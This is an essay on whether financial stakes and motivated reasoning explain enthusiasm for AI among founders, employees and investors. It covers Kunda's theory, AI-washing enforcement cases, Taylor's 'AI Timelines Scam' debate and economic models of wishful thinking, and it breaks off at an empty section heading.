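# Financial stakes and motivated reasoning as explanations of enthusiasm for AI, and how researchers test them

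## What the explanation claims, and what else could explain enthusiasm

Many of the people who speak most favourably about artificial intelligence (AI), or who expect it to advance fastest, stand to make money from it. Founders, employees and investors own shares in AI companies, and academics apply for grants that grow when the field is in favour. Critics often attribute this enthusiasm to money. Their explanation draws on motivated reasoning, a long-studied idea in psychology that people tend to arrive at the conclusions they want. Researchers can test whether it applies to AI by running experiments, comparing forecasters and examining records of how people invest. But the explanation is ambiguous, because it can mean that people overstate what they believe or that they are sincerely too optimistic. Others may hold the same optimistic views for reasons unrelated to their income.

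A case from early 2026 shows the usual pattern. On 12 February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Axios, in *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), ranked the round among the largest private ones in the technology industry's history. The next day, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, which Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei predicted a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in intellect and can do the digital work that people do. He put the chance of this within ten years at about 90%. He also had a hunch that it would take one to three years, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing".

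Three months later Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, advised people not to listen to the heads of AI companies. He said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that they have a "vested interest" in making their own products sound powerful. LeCun was talking about chief executives in general, not responding to that interview, but his remark applies to it.

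Amodei has a financial stake in AI because he gains or loses money depending on how AI fares or how people regard it. Equity, salaries, research funding and consulting fees all create such a stake. LeCun has one too, through his company AMI Labs, which is trying to overcome the reasoning limits he sees in today's models. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026, The Next Web reported. A stake becomes a conflict of interest when the person who holds it also owes someone an impartial judgement, as a scientist does when advising a government. The term describes the person's position rather than the quality of their judgement, which may be good or bad whether or not they have a conflict.

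### Two meanings of "vested interest"

LeCun's remark leaves open whether the executives believe what they say. Their claims may be strategic exaggeration, which means saying something more favourable than they believe because they gain financially if listeners believe it. Or the claims may come from motivated reasoning, which means searching for, weighing or recalling evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, while sincerely believing that conclusion.

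Critics mix accusations of dishonesty with accusations of delusion. While LeCun was still at Meta, a Threads user asked him whether Amodei was an "AI Doomer", an "AI Hyper" or both. According to The Decoder, LeCun replied that Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex", and called him "deluded" about the dangers and power of current systems. These accusations differ because a deluded speaker believes what he says. A superiority complex, if Amodei had one, could also distort his beliefs without any financial motive.

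Other critics describe the financial pressures without addressing the speaker's state of mind. The German AI researcher Kristian Kersting told Tom Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". In 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might arrive "in a few thousand days". TechSpot linked the prediction to the funding round OpenAI was then seeking. The computer scientist Grady Booch responded, in a post quoted by BGR, that AI hype "serves only to inflate valuations" and to win attention. His criticism would apply equally whether or not the speaker believed the hype.

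Exaggeration and motivated reasoning require different evidence. Someone who exaggerates gives the public an estimate they don't privately believe, so a leaked memo can expose the gap. A motivated reasoner believes the public estimate and will repeat it under oath. Proof that Amodei means what he says would rule out exaggeration, but his stake could still have shaped his belief.

Some speech falls in between. Amodei gave Patel several figures, including the 90% chance within ten years and the hunch of one to three years. An executive who repeated only the shortest figure to investors would say nothing false, but would give them a rosier picture than the full set does. That is closer to exaggeration than to self-deception, because the executive knows what was left out.

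### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave an influential account of how sincere distortion works in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Either goal affects reasoning by influencing which beliefs and strategies the person uses.

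In Kunda's account, someone with a directional goal tries to be rational and looks for a justification that would persuade a "dispassionate observer", rather than simply deciding to believe. They search their memory for facts and rules that could support the conclusion they want, and may combine these into new beliefs that support it further. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe that they will succeed academically may recall more past successes than failures, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits them to study. They then feel justified because they do not notice that they consulted only part of what they know, or that they would have recalled different things if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, called this the "illusion of objectivity".

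The need for a justification also limits motivated reasoning. Kunda wrote that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and that strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike. If she is right, a financial stake should have little effect on what a founder believes about last month's revenue. It could have much more effect on what the founder believes AI will be able to do in 2030, because the evidence allows a wide range of answers. A founder who wants fast progress can justify expecting it by remembering the predictions that came true and attributing each failure of a model to a flaw that the next version will fix, and some of these reasons may be good.

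Money can also create an accuracy goal. Amodei told Patel that if Anthropic bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year from the end of 2027, and its revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Optimism helps him raise capital, but it could bankrupt the company if it leads him to order too many data centres. The research on accuracy goals that Kunda reviewed did not address what happens when a person also wants a particular answer. The size of a financial stake alone therefore does not show how much it will bias a person's beliefs.

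Kunda was partly replying to an objection that also applies to AI. In the 1970s, critics argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. People might draw self-serving conclusions because those conclusions seemed plausible given what they already believed. A founder who has always expected rapid progress will see each new model as confirmation, whether or not they own shares. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan similarly objected that the charge is circular unless the accuser identifies a specific mechanism and gives a plausible account of how it operated. Otherwise, the only evidence that a belief's usefulness caused it is that the belief was useful.

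### Optimism that money did not cause

Two further explanations predict optimism at AI companies without any distortion. One is a selection effect, in which a group's views differ from other people's because people with those views chose to join it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, offered this explanation in the article where Barfield quoted Kersting. People who are "very optimistic about how powerful the present techniques are", he suggested, are more likely to work for the companies betting on those techniques.

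Amodei's history fits this in part. He told Patel he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that raw computing power, data and a few other ingredients matter far more than clever methods. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so shares in it cannot have produced the idea, although he already worked in the field. He recalled that his confidence was about 50% when he first saw the effects of scale in 2019, compared with 90% in 2026. His stake and the models' abilities both grew over those years, so his case alone cannot show which explains the rise.

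A selection effect can also make a group wrong when nobody in it has reasoned badly. Suppose that some milestone is 20 years away, and that five researchers, working honestly from imperfect evidence, estimate 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years. Their average is correct. If the two with the shortest estimates join AI companies, the average becomes 12.5 years inside the companies and 25 years outside. The average is now too short inside and too long outside, even though none of the researchers changed their estimate by joining.

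The remaining possibility is that insiders are more optimistic because they know something that outsiders do not. Quartz reported Altman as saying that OpenAI has better models than the ones it offers but lacks the computing capacity to serve them. Someone who has used such a model might reasonably expect faster progress than someone who has seen only the public ones. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours writes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that company leaders have the best view of coming systems, but that as a group they also have a selection bias towards optimism and want to raise funds.

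Inside knowledge gives only limited support to long-range forecasts, because an unreleased model is better evidence about the next year than about the next ten. Employees also see the training runs that fail, which could make them more pessimistic than outsiders. And a company without an impressive unreleased model would have the same commercial reason to hint that it had one.

### What the enthusiasm is about, and whose it is

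People can be enthusiastic about how capable AI is, how soon it will advance, or the good it might do, and they can be enthusiastic about one of these without the others. Amodei expects very fast progress but has a reputation as a "doomer". LeCun told Axios that AI tools are powerful but that human-level AI is "quite a while" away. He is still optimistic about the effects, and expects new jobs to replace old ones and everyone to be the boss of a staff of AI agents.

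A financial stake may affect each of these beliefs differently. Claims about present ability help to sell a product, but customers can try the product, which limits how much a company gains by exaggerating. Claims about speed support the valuation of a company whose largest profits lie in the future, and investors may wait years to check those claims. It is harder to tell which claims about whether AI will do good serve a company's commercial interest. Reassurance may please regulators and customers, but Kersting thinks warnings of danger also serve the companies, by making everyone else dependent on those companies.

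Claims about speed usually take the form of AI timelines, which forecast when AI will reach a stated level of ability, often as probabilities by year. Amodei's figures are an example. If no "country of geniuses" exists by early 2029, that alone will not prove his even-odds hunch wrong, but a long series of such forecasts that all turned out too early would suggest a systematic error.

Many timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most intellectual work as well as people. Definitions vary a good deal:

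- OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", as Information Age noted.
- One large survey of AI researchers asked about machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than people, while the forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part test that includes robotics, according to 80,000 Hours.
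- George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general and barely articulate.

Because of this looseness, a financial stake can also influence which definition of AGI a speaker uses. When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Musser notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. A speaker can therefore choose the definition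 that flatters the product without lying or misreading any evidence. In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025) argue that the definitions in use mostly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it.

"Public enthusiasm" is also ambiguous. It can mean what founders, investors and researchers say in public, or the attitudes of the general public. Most people in the second group have never seen an unreleased model and did not choose a career because of an AI forecast. Some own AI shares, perhaps through a pension fund, but many have a larger stake in their jobs, which may lead them to hope that AI advances slowly. Proof that owning shares influences founders' forecasts would not explain why an office worker likes AI. That worker may find it useful, or may have got the founders' opinions from the news.

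### Observations that would separate the explanations

Suppose a founder gave away all their shares. If their optimism was strategic exaggeration, their public forecast could change immediately while their private one stayed the same. If it came from motivated reasoning, their private forecast might change later, probably slowly, because they would still remember the old justifications. If it came from a selection effect or an information advantage, neither forecast would change, but in the case of an information advantage, outsiders should come to agree with the founder once they saw the same systems.

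More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. For example, an optimist might join a company, see an impressive model there, give little thought to its failures, and exaggerate the forecast for investors.

| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic exaggeration | Speakers give more cautious forecasts in private than in public | Private forecasts match public ones |
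| Motivated reasoning | People who receive a stake by chance become sincerely more optimistic than people who do not | Giving people a stake, or removing it, leaves their sincere beliefs unchanged |
| Selection effect | Insiders were just as optimistic before they joined | Insiders' optimism grew after they joined, and similar people who stayed outside did not change |
| Information advantage | Insiders' forecasts prove more accurate, and outsiders move towards them after seeing the same systems | Insiders' forecasts prove no more accurate than outsiders', or miss more often on the early side |

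## Why observers suspect financial motives

Critics who distrust the AI industry's optimism usually start from the large sums at stake. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, as Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported. Its valuation had been $380 billion in February and, according to Dina's *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026), $965 billion in June.

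### The money at stake

Anthropic's employees own much of the company. According to its registration documents, they held about 1.8 billion stock options, which let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the total value at $232 billion for about 5,300 employees, or almost $44 million each. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) gives a similar average. Individual holdings varied widely. According to estimates in *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (IANS, 2026), about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million, and some 600 of them held more than $100 million.

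Holdings of this size tie an employee's wealth to what investors think of AI. A one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of 2.9 billion options and awards by about $2.9 billion, or roughly $550,000 per employee on average. The figure is rough because some of the awards may depend on how long an employee stays.

Employees can also sell shares before anyone can check the forecasts. In June, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. Companies that go public usually make insiders wait several months before selling, but IANS reported that Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell a limited portion of their shares from the first day of trading. An employee who sold in November 2026 keeps the proceeds even if Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" turns out to be wrong.

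According to Cameron, Anthropic's seven founders are each worth more than $20 billion. Fore reported that they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge reduces their personal financial stake but does not remove it. A founder with $20 billion in shares would keep $4 billion, and a higher share price would increase both that sum and the amount the founder could give to causes they care about.

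OpenAI has not yet gone public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI*. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) added that Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI on revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026, citing safety, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. The finances may have been the real reason, but a chief executive worried about safety would have made the same announcement.

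People outside the laboratories have financial stakes too. The actor Ashton Kutcher's venture capital firm invested $435 million in Anthropic, a stake now worth around $7 billion. Banks earn fees when they sell a company's shares. Cameron reported that David Trainer, who runs the investment research firm New Constructs, called the listing a test of "investor gullibility" and wrote that "Wall Street has a long track record of choosing dollars over truth".

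### What the critics argue

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the broadest case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies, and hype as pressure to buy or invest before it is too late. In their account, both sellers and employers profit from the hype. A manager who accepts that software can do a job has a reason to cut the job or pay less for it, even if the software does it badly. Bender and Hanna therefore expect employers to be receptive to exaggerated claims.

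Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more selective. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they apply the title phrase to AI that does not and cannot work as its sellers advertise. They find most of it in predictive AI, such as software that forecasts who will commit a crime or fall ill, and they accept that generative AI is useful for many tasks. One of their examples is the health records company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an accuracy of 76% to 83%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. When University of Michigan researchers tested the tool on their own hospital's patients in 2021, it scored 63%. Hospitals had been using it for years by then, and Epic had kept the tool's workings private.

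Narayanan and Kapoor also blame researchers and journalists. Savannah Thais, then at Columbia University, focused on researchers in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024). Thais wrote that private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and that many leading academics receive substantial support from technology companies. Investors supply plenty of money but expect quick results. Thais argued that under these conditions researchers fall into what Steve Rayner called the "novelty trap", in which they have an incentive to exaggerate how fast and inventive their work is and to play down doubts about its safety and reliability. Their funding depends on what they promise, and the problems they play down usually emerge later and often harm other people.

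Thais gave two examples of companies that misled people to sell their products. Baidu, the Chinese search company, cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and could then use the inflated result in its marketing. Amazon misrepresented how the police could use its facial recognition software.

Most of Thais's explanation, however, does not involve money. Developers test systems on tidy data that do not reflect real use. They take a high score on a multiple-choice test as proof of understanding, and they have grown up with science fiction. A researcher with no shares and a permanent post could overstate a result for any of these reasons.

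Thais also defines hype as any claim without rigorous empirical or theoretical support, so hype can still turn out to be true. In 2017 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for self-driving cars, said "we can realize this vision right now". Thais listed this among the industry's excesses. Huang was years early, but Waymo's cars have since carried paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. A forecast's lack of support when it was made is a reason to give it little weight, but does not establish that the forecaster's income produced it or that it will prove false.

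### Cases of AI washing

In some cases, regulators have gone further than the critics and established what a company claimed, what it did and how it gained. The offence, usually called AI washing, is overstating how much a product uses AI or what its AI can do.

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, in a machine-learning system that helped choose investments, but it had built no such system. According to the SEC, Delphia conceded this to the agency's examiners in 2021 but went on making similar claims until 2023. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

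The Delphia case comes close to proof of strategic exaggeration, because what the firm told its customers contradicted what it told its regulator. Prosecutors made a similar allegation in April 2025 against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed users' purchases. The prosecutors alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

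Other cases prove less about what the speaker believed. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and in 2024 it agreed to pay $193,000 to settle a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC objected that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. A deceptive advertisement can break American consumer law even if the advertiser believes it, so the FTC did not need to find out whether DoNotPay's managers were lying or had simply avoided checking the claim.

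These cases show that some people exaggerate about AI for money and that investors and customers believe them. They are weak evidence of how common the practice is, because regulators choose which firms to pursue. They also involve small companies that misdescribed an existing product. An investigator could count how many of Nate's purchases software had completed, but can't check a long-range forecast that way.

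### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, applied this suspicion to forecasts in a 2019 essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*. The essay begins with an AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build AGI even sooner. Taylor described this to a colleague, who called it "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it.

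Taylor starts by arguing that the leader of an expensive project has to claim it is worth the expense, and that an AI project is worth more if powerful AI is possible soon. Funders will therefore tend to back people who predict early success. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project, to which the European Union gave €1.3 billion, by Taylor's figure. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a simulation of the human brain was ten years away, but none existed in 2019.

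Fear of rivals increases the pressure, because if China or a competing company might build AGI first, one's own side needs money at once. Taylor compared this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when the US Air Force wrongly claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead and used the claim to justify building more weapons. The same fear is also a reason to keep strategy discussions private, which prevents outsiders from checking the forecasts.

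The last part of the argument concerns how critics are treated. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the field, pointed out the limits of deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. Some researchers told him to propose an alternative or to raise his objections within the field rather than in the press. Taylor thought that the demand for an alternative distorted the debate, because critics could meet it only by offering another route to AGI, which gave people another reason to think that AGI might come soon. As a sign of how far the distortion had spread, Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

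Despite the essay's title, Taylor attributed the distortion largely to motivated reasoning and did not accuse most of these people of consciously lying. Taylor also accepted that deep learning was a major advance and did not claim certainty that AGI was more than 20 years away. Taylor allowed that some researchers might have private information pointing to an earlier date, but thought this unlikely. Taylor described the essay's case as "highly suggestive evidence, not deductive proof".

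The blogger Scott Alexander replied that words such as "scam" and "lie" should not cover honest reports of biased reasoning, since readers will take them as accusations of fraud. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines, but objected that a list of pressures in one direction does not show which way the overall bias runs. Someone could write an equally persuasive essay about pressures in the opposite direction, just as one could list reasons why people might be biased towards the Democratic Party without mentioning any that favour the Republicans.

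Alexander appealed to Bayes' theorem, which gives the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The evidence that forecasts are, on balance, biased towards early dates is that a critic has found several pressures in that direction. Suppose a critic would find such pressures 95% of the time if forecasts were biased this way and 90% of the time if they were not. A reader who began at even odds should then move only from 50% to about 51%. The evidence would be much stronger if a critic could rarely find such pressures unless forecasts were biased this way.

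Taylor answered that no one could honestly write an equally compelling essay about bias towards late dates. Taylor added that courts do not refuse to hear a case because a lawyer could argue the other side. This is a fair defence of publishing a one-sided essay, but a court hears both sides before it decides.

One commenter argued that long timelines were the dominant view among researchers because people who had lived through earlier collapses in AI funding feared that hype would cause another. If so, money was also pushing established academics towards caution. Another wrote that a researcher could get most of the benefits by promising great things from narrow AI while calling AGI remote. The treatment of Marcus was also weak evidence, because two of the critics Taylor had quoted thought AGI was distant themselves and had no obvious reason to silence him to protect short timelines. One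 replied that he was considerably more sceptical about AGI than Marcus was, and the other, LeCun, had long been telling the public that intelligent machines were far off.

Alexander added that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked at nonprofits, where nobody owns shares. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, with four others. When Bender and Hanna discussed it on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they introduced the five writers by their credentials and their ties to one online community. Nonprofits rely on donors, and some commenters thought this gave them their own reasons to exaggerate, but that incentive differs from the one created by an employee's shares and needs separate evidence.

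The exchange left Taylor's main question open. Taylor had described a plausible mechanism and shown that parts of it had operated in other large projects, but had not measured its strength in AI or compared it with the pressures towards caution. Alexander suggested starting with a survey of AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Six years later, a commenter who had expected public enthusiasm for AI to crash wrote that the boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 that people underrated the technology. Taylor could still have been right about the incentives, because people sometimes reach a true conclusion for a bad reason.

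### Why the suspicion comes easily

Well before the current enthusiasm for AI, psychologists had documented that people tend to overestimate how much money motivates others. Chip Heath called this the extrinsic incentives bias in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* (1999). Extrinsic incentives are rewards such as pay or job security, while intrinsic ones lie in the work itself. In one study, Heath asked MBA students to rank what motivated customer service representatives at Citibank, and compared their answers with the representatives' own rankings.

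| Feature of the job | Rank given by MBA students | Rank given by the representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of pay | 1 | 7 |
| Job security | 2 | 5 |
| Fringe benefits | 3 | 4 |
| Praise from a supervisor | 4 | 8 |
| Feeling good about oneself | 5 | 6 |
| Developing skills | 6 | 1 |
| Accomplishing something worthwhile | 7 | 2 |
| Learning new things | 8 | 3 |

The two orders are roughly opposite, with a rank correlation of about −0.64, where −1 would be an exact reversal. Heath also described a survey of almost 500 people preparing for the American law school entrance test. Of these, 64% said they wanted to be lawyers because the law interested them, but only 12% thought this was true of their peers, and 62% thought their peers were motivated by money.

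Heath's comparison relies on what people say about themselves, and the Citibank representatives may have played down their interest in pay. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner partly avoided this problem in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998) by measuring how much a payment mattered. They asked students whether they would give blood, either for $15 or for nothing, and what share of their fellow students would agree. A little over 70% were willing with payment, and a little over 60% without it. The students predicted about 60% with payment and about a third without. They expected the $15 to matter roughly three times as much as it did, mainly because they underestimated how many people would volunteer for nothing. In later experiments, students also overestimated how closely people's views on smoking and abortion policies followed their personal interests.

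Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich studied suspicions about biased judgement, which are closer to what critics say about AI forecasts. In *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment* (1999), they asked husbands and wives how much of the responsibility they bore for good and bad things in their shared life, and to predict their spouse's answers. People expected their spouse to claim too much credit for the good things and accept too little blame for the bad ones. But spouses tended to claim more than their share of both, probably because people remember their own actions better than anyone else's. Kruger and Gilovich called the mistaken expectation naive cynicism, and also found it among people playing a video game together.

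The spouses were biased, but their partners were wrong about the cause. The same could happen with AI. An engineer who watches a model improve every week will remember its successes more vividly than an outsider does, and may overestimate future progress for that reason alone. A critic who notices the error will probably blame the engineer's shares, but if memory is the cause, selling the shares would not correct the forecast.

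Financial stakes may still influence enthusiasm in the AI industry. People who ignore a $15 inducement may not ignore a holding that averages almost $44 million. The Citibank representatives also had little to gain from believing any particular thing about the future of banking, and none of the three projects tested whether owning part of a company changes what a person expects from its technology. The projects did find that observers suspect financial motives too readily, even where those motives are weak, so the fact that many people suspect AI enthusiasts of being motivated by money is poor evidence that they are.

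Anthropic's recent growth makes its employees' motives especially hard to judge from outside. The company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS, so more than four-fifths of its present workforce joined after that. By then its shares were already valuable and its leaders were predicting very powerful AI within a few years, so a recruit could have come for the money, for the work, or because they believed those predictions.

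## How a financial stake could change what a person believes

Someone who joins an AI company mainly for the money may still come to share its leaders' expectations. Those expectations may be pleasant to hold or useful at work, and owning shares may change which news the person reads. Economists have described these processes in some detail, and researchers can test the predictions that follow.

### The pleasure of an optimistic belief

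Economic models usually assume that people do best with accurate beliefs, because these lead to better decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, added that people enjoy looking forward to good things. An investor who expects to be rich next year is happier today than one who expects to break even. But the optimist acts on the belief, and may save too little or take too much risk. In their model, people hold whichever beliefs make them happiest on average over time, counting both the anticipation and the eventual outcome.

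A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose an employee of an AI company is judging how likely it is that very capable AI will arrive within ten years. Let p be the probability that an unbiased person would give on the same evidence, and q the probability that the employee comes to believe. The employee ends up with the value of q that maximises

sVq − (c/2)(q − p)²

Here V is the stake, meaning how much richer the employee will be if the AI arrives. The emotional weight s is the pleasure that each expected dollar brings, and c is the cost of distorting the belief. The first term is the pleasure of anticipation, which rises steadily with q. The second is the harm from acting on a wrong belief, which grows with the square of the error. The best q is the point where a little more optimism would add as much harm as pleasure, so that sV = c(q − p). Rearranging gives

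q = p + sV/c

as long as the result is not above 1. The table assumes an unbiased probability of 30% and one unit of pleasure for each million dollars expected.

| Stake (V) | Cost of distortion (c) | Distortion (sV/c) | Belief (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 points | 30% |
| $10 million | 100 | 10 points | 40% |
| $20 million | 100 | 20 points | 50% |
| $20 million | 400 | 5 points | 35% |

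The values of s and c are invented, so only the direction of the effects matters. Belief moves further from the evidence as the stake grows, and back toward it as the penalty for error increases.

For the employee with $10 million at stake, raising the belief from 30% to 31% adds 0.1 units of pleasure and takes away only 0.005. Brunnermeier and Parker describe this as a first-order gain set against a second-order loss, which implies that anyone with a stake should be at least slightly biased. They regard the process as subconscious, and suggest that people start with an optimistic impression and examine it harder when a mistake would do more harm.

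The cost of error depends on what a person does with the belief. An employee who can't yet sell any shares, and whose work would be the same under any forecast, loses little by being wrong. A chief executive who orders data centres based on a forecast could lose the company, as Amodei acknowledged to Patel. If the cost of error rises in proportion to the stake, so that c = kV where k is constant, the formula becomes q = p + s/k, which doesn't depend on the stake. A founder with $20 billion would then be no more biased than an employee with $10 million. The common assumption that the richest insiders are the most biased therefore holds only if their losses from error don't rise in proportion to their stakes.

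In Brunnermeier and Parker's full model, optimism also affects what people buy. Investors are drawn to assets that, like lottery tickets, offer a small chance of an enormous gain, even when they should expect to lose money on them. If the true chance of the gain is 2%, a buyer can imagine that it is much higher, but someone betting against the asset can imagine it at most two percentage points lower. Shares in a young AI company are somewhat like these assets.

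The model also applies to people who bet against an asset. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, identical investors consider an asset that has a 75% chance of doing well. About 78% of them come to believe the chance is 82%, and buy it. The rest come to believe it is 38%, and bet against it. Both groups enjoy expecting their own bet to pay off. Someone who has bet against AI shares could therefore be thinking just as wishfully as someone who owns them.

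### Testing the model's predictions

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested a model of this kind in five experiments with 1,714 people. In each trial of the first four, participants saw a pattern and had to say which of two types it was. One type carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock in the first experiment and of losing money in the other three. Participants' answers could not affect whether this happened, and correct answers could earn a bonus, so they had a material reason to report what they saw. Yet they were less accurate when the pattern was the threatening type.

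People showed more wishful thinking when patterns were harder to see, as the model predicts. The model's predictions about stakes had less support. Larger possible losses made people more anxious but had no significant effect on wishful thinking. Raising the bonus for accuracy, by up to 200 times, did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments. A larger bonus reduced it only in the fourth, where participants could see the pattern better by putting in more effort. For forecasts of AI, this suggests that a penalty for being wrong may do little to correct a biased forecaster who has no way of finding better evidence.

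In the fifth experiment, participants showed wishful thinking when the researchers framed the money as a loss, but leaned towards pessimism when it was framed as a gain. This complicates the usual story about AI shares, because people tend to think of them as a chance to get rich. The story may still fit an employee who already counts on $44 million and would experience a fall in the share price as a loss. Judging a pattern on a screen is also very different from forming a view of AI over several years, which allows more time to find excuses and provides more evidence to choose from.

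In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argued that beliefs can be useful as well as pleasant. Confidence helps people persevere with long projects, and people who are convinced find it easier to convince others. A founder who expects AGI soon may keep working through setbacks and pitch better to investors. Founders who exaggerate for strategic reasons could therefore come to believe what they say. Experiments on self-persuasion have found that people's views move towards a position they have to argue for.

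### What owners notice and remember

People who own something tend to follow news about it, so an owner of AI shares should be better informed about AI than someone who reads nothing about it. But the owner becomes biased if the extra attention goes mostly to good news. *Choosing to Disagree* (Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi, 2024) cites earlier evidence that investors look up their portfolios on days when the market has done well.

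Suppose ten encouraging reports about AI and ten discouraging ones come out in a year. If an owner reads nine of the encouraging reports and four of the discouraging ones, 69% of what the owner reads is encouraging, compared with 50% of all the reports. The owner could correct for this by remembering which reports went unread. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that people who understand how their evidence was selected won't necessarily end up biased, but that most research suggests people don't understand this selection well.

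Avoiding bad news is one of three methods of self-deception that Bénabou and Tirole describe. They call it strategic ignorance. Their example is people at risk of Huntington's disease who refuse a free and accurate test. Another method is reality denial, in which a person receives the bad news but explains it away or remembers it as better than it was. Even someone who knows that they tend to forget bad news can only partly correct for this, because they can't reconstruct everything they have forgotten.

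The remaining method, self-signalling, is treating one's own past choice as evidence. An engineer who gave up a secure job to join an AI company might later reason that they must have had good grounds for expecting rapid progress. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Identity, Dignity, and Taboos*, argue that people with more wealth or more of a career invested in something have more reason to see it as valuable. On this view, a professor who has spent 20 years on neural networks, or on a rival method, has a stake in that method even without owning any shares.

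A stake can also affect whose evidence a person trusts. Banerjee and colleagues extended the theory of pleasant beliefs to a market in which each investor has some private information and the price reflects what everyone else knows. Investors feel more certain if they think their own information is precise, and if they also think others know little, they can look forward to making money from them. So investors who start out identical come to overrate their own research and dismiss other people's. They all ignore prices that carry little information, and only a minority learn from prices that carry more. This result is theoretical, but it suggests why a venture capitalist might remain confident despite many sceptical forecasts.

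### Pressure inside companies

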